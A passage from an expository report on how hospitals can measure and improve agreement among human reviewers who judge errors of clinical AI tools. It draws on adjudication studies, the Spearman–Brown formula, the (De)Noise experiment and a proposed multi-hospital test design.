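Independent double review reveals disagreement but doesn't reduce it until someone decides how to resolve it. Reviewers often discuss their differences until they agree. The students with minimal training did this, but their agreed judgments on whether missing data could distort a trial's results still had a kappa of only 0.10 with the experts' judgments.

Discussion can even move groups apart. In an experiment on applications for research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, several panels of experienced reviewers scored the same applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports their agreement as alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. Similarly, if a hospital sends disputes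 about an AI tool to a committee, the members may come to agree on a decision when a second committee would agree on the opposite one. The hospital could detect this only by testing two committees.

Large medical trials often send uncertain outcomes, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, to a central committee. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) examined whether this changes the results in 47 trials with 275,078 patients. It divided the treatment effect according to on-site staff by the effect according to the committee, so a ratio of 1 means both gave the same answer. The average ratio was 1.00 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.04).

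The committees and the staff may still have disagreed about individual patients. Suppose a committee overturns the on-site verdict on 20 patients in each arm of a trial, adding ten events and removing ten. The event totals and the estimated effect stay the same. Such errors can cancel out in a trial, but a hospital acts on each verdict about its AI tool separately.

When on-site staff knew who had received which treatment, the ratio seemed to depend on how cases were selected for the committee. In ten trials where the committee examined only events the staff had identified, the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). In two trials where the committee found events independently, it was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12), which would mean that the new treatment looked better in the staff's assessments than in the committee's. Both intervals include 1, and the second subgroup has only two trials, but the difference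 between the subgroups was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Cochrane suggests that committees may be most useful when on-site staff know the treatment and are likely to misclassify outcomes.

Staff who judge an AI tool's errors have usually seen its output, so they resemble those on-site staff. If they also choose which cases go to the panel, the panel cannot correct errors the staff missed. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (2017) points out that even trials have no settled way to organise adjudication. For an AI audit, the cautious choice is to send the panel a random sample of undisputed cases along with the disputed ones.

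### Averaging several judgements

Averaging has the firmest mathematical basis of these remedies. If r is the ICC for one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the ICC for the average of k raters:

ICC for k raters = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With the total variance set to 1, the ICC for an average of k raters is r / [r + (1 − r)/k], which simplifies to kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

For the severity of harm in chatbot replies, one psychiatrist's ICC was 0.186. Three raters give 0.558/1.372, or 0.41. To find how many raters a target T requires, we rearrange the formula:

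k = T(1 − r) / [r(1 − T)]

Reaching 0.75 would take 14 raters (13.1 before rounding up). That number is uncertain because the 95% interval for the single-rater ICC ran from 0.102 to 0.272. The hospital would need 27 raters at the low end of the interval and nine at the high end. Three psychiatrists scoring 360 replies on eight factors produced 8,640 ratings, and 14 would have to produce 40,320.

The formula assumes that the raters are drawn from one pool and interchangeable, and that their errors are independent. When those assumptions hold, averaging the ratings cancels the errors. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all the raters share, or settle which standard is right when they hold different ones.

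Suppose a chatbot's reply recommends professional help but never states that it comes from an AI. Lenient raters give it 4 for boundaries and strict raters give it 2. At one hospital, four-fifths of the psychiatrists are lenient, so the average approaches 3.6 as more of them take part. At another, four-fifths are strict, and the average approaches 2.4. If both hospitals require an average of at least 3, the first approves the reply and the second rejects it. Adding raters makes each hospital's average more precise but doesn't bring the hospitals closer to agreement. This example is hypothetical, but agreement on boundaries among the psychiatrists actually studied was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203.

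A hospital should average scores only after checking that the raters mean the same thing by them. Averaging is easy and sensible when raters are estimating a number that has a true answer, such as how many scans a faulty tool has affected. If they disagree about how a chatbot should treat its users, the hospital has to choose a rule instead.

### Algorithmic help in the (De)Noise experiment

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, ran one of the few experiments that compared several remedies directly. They recruited 660 people online in the United States to estimate the prices of New York apartments from details such as floor area and monthly fees, and excluded 17 who failed an attention check. Everyone practised on ten apartments with the real prices as feedback, then estimated 30 more. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five ways of reviewing their estimates:

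- **T1:** one apartment at a time, without help
- **T2:** one at a time, with a statistical model's estimate of the price
- **T3:** 15 randomly chosen pairs of apartments, side by side
- **T4:** 15 pairs that an algorithm chose because the person had ranked them in the opposite order to the one it predicted most people would choose
- **T5:** the same as T4, but with a message explaining how most people would rank the pair

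Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured the accuracy of participants' estimates by their average distance from the real listing price, and consistency by their average distance from the mean of all participants' estimates.

| Review | Estimates changed | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, no help | 29% | $8,000 (not significant) | $2,000 (not significant) |
| T2, model's price | 67% | $105,000 | $122,000 |
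| T3, random pairs | 29% | Under $1,000 (not significant) | None |
| T4, chosen pairs | 39% | $33,000 | $26,000 |
| T5, chosen pairs and message | 43% | $28,000 | $26,000 |

Every treatment that worked relied on an algorithm. People who reviewed their estimates unaided changed more than a quarter of them without becoming noticeably more accurate or consistent, so simply asking reviewers to reconsider may achieve little. Comparing pairs helped only when software chose pairs that were worth comparing, and telling people why it had chosen them made no significant difference.

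The large gain in consistency from T2 is partly automatic, since people who move towards the same number also move towards each other, even if the number is wrong. The gain in accuracy shows that the advice was good, and the researchers could measure it only because apartments have prices to compare the estimates with.

T4 doesn't need true prices, so it is more relevant to severity grades. To build it, the researchers had 800 other people compare pairs of apartments and trained a model on their answers. A hospital could similarly collect its reviewers' rankings of past AI errors, then ask each reviewer to reconsider pairs that most colleagues had ranked the other way. But this method pushes people towards the majority view. The majority was a good guide for apartments, and the model's rankings matched the order of the real prices 88.5% of the time. If most of a hospital's reviewers underrate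 delayed results, the method would push the few who don't towards the same mistake.

Choosing pairs also took time, and people in T4 spent longer on the review than on their original estimates. They were members of the public with no stake in the outcome, so doctors reviewing a tool they use every day might be less likely to change their estimates.

### Designing a test

A hospital can test whether its procedure works before relying on it. The following design tests the procedure for the collapsed-lung tool, in which a designated lead must choose between "carry on", "investigate" and "suspend". The test needs 24 leads, one from each of 24 hospitals, because a single hospital has too few.

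1. Prepare 80 monitoring files from past records. In half of them, replace the tool's outputs with those of a deliberately weakened version, so that the right answer is known. Divide the files at random into two sets of 40, each with 20 faulty and 20 sound.
2. Have all 24 leads judge the first set alone, using their normal methods.
3. Draw lots to choose 12 leads who receive the written procedure and learn to use it. The other 12 spend the same time discussing monitoring in general.
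4. Two months later, have everyone judge both sets, mixed together in random order.

Agreement is the share of pairs of leads who choose the same action. With 12 leads there are 66 pairs for each file. If ten leads choose "investigate" and two choose "carry on", 46 of the pairs match, or 70%. Invented results might look like this:

| Agreement | With the procedure | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
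| First set, before | 55% | 55% |
| First set, after | 82% | 64% |
| New files, after | 74% | 57% |

Without a comparison group, the hospitals would attribute the full 27-point improvement to the procedure. But the leads in the comparison group improved by 9 points through practice or memory, which leaves 18 points for the procedure. On the new files, which nobody could remember, the gap between the two groups is 17 points. If the gap had appeared only on the old files, the leads using the procedure would probably have learned the answers to particular cases rather than how to apply it.

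Everyone should stay in their original group for the analysis, including leads who ignored the procedure, because those who choose to follow it may be more careful people who would have agreed anyway. The hospitals can record how many leads followed the procedure and report that separately.

Four results belong beside the agreement figures:

- the share of faulty files on which the lead took action
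- the share of sound files on which the lead took action needlessly
- the time from the arrival of the evidence to the decision
- the harm to patients from faults that the lead left uncorrected

Paper files can supply the first two. The others need a live trial, perhaps with hospitals adopting the procedure in random order so that the later ones serve as a comparison. The harm from delay can easily outweigh a gain in consistency. If a faulty tool causes three late diagnoses a day and a panel takes ten days to agree on suspending it, 30 patients are diagnosed late in the meantime.

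A procedure that reduces disagreement also makes its accuracy harder to measure. If 12 leads apply the same rule and always reach the same verdict, their answers on 40 faulty files give only 40 independent results, not 480. A miss rate of 30% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 80 faulty files, and recruiting more leads would not help.

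### How more agreement can mean worse decisions

Suppose that 20 of 100 monitoring files contain a dangerous fault. Leads using their own judgement act on 80% of the faulty files and 20% of the sound ones, and they make their mistakes independently. The hospital then introduces a fixed trigger that is set too high, and everyone applies it correctly.

| | Own judgement | Trigger set too high |
|---|---|---|
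| Chance that two leads agree on a file | 68% | 100% |
| Files handled correctly (of 100) | 80 | 86 |
| Faults missed (of 20) | 4 | 10 |
| Needless investigations (of 80) | 16 | 4 |

Agreement is perfect, and overall accuracy has risen because most files are sound and the trigger rarely flags sound files. But the leads now miss more than twice as many faults. The procedure prevents 12 needless investigations but adds six missed faults, so it makes decisions worse if a missed fault is more than twice as bad as a needless investigation. That is surely true here, because the fault can delay treatment for a collapsed lung.

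A second reviewer would no longer help, because both leads would miss the same faults. The hospital can correct everyone's decisions at once by lowering the trigger, but it will know to do so only if it has counted the missed faults.
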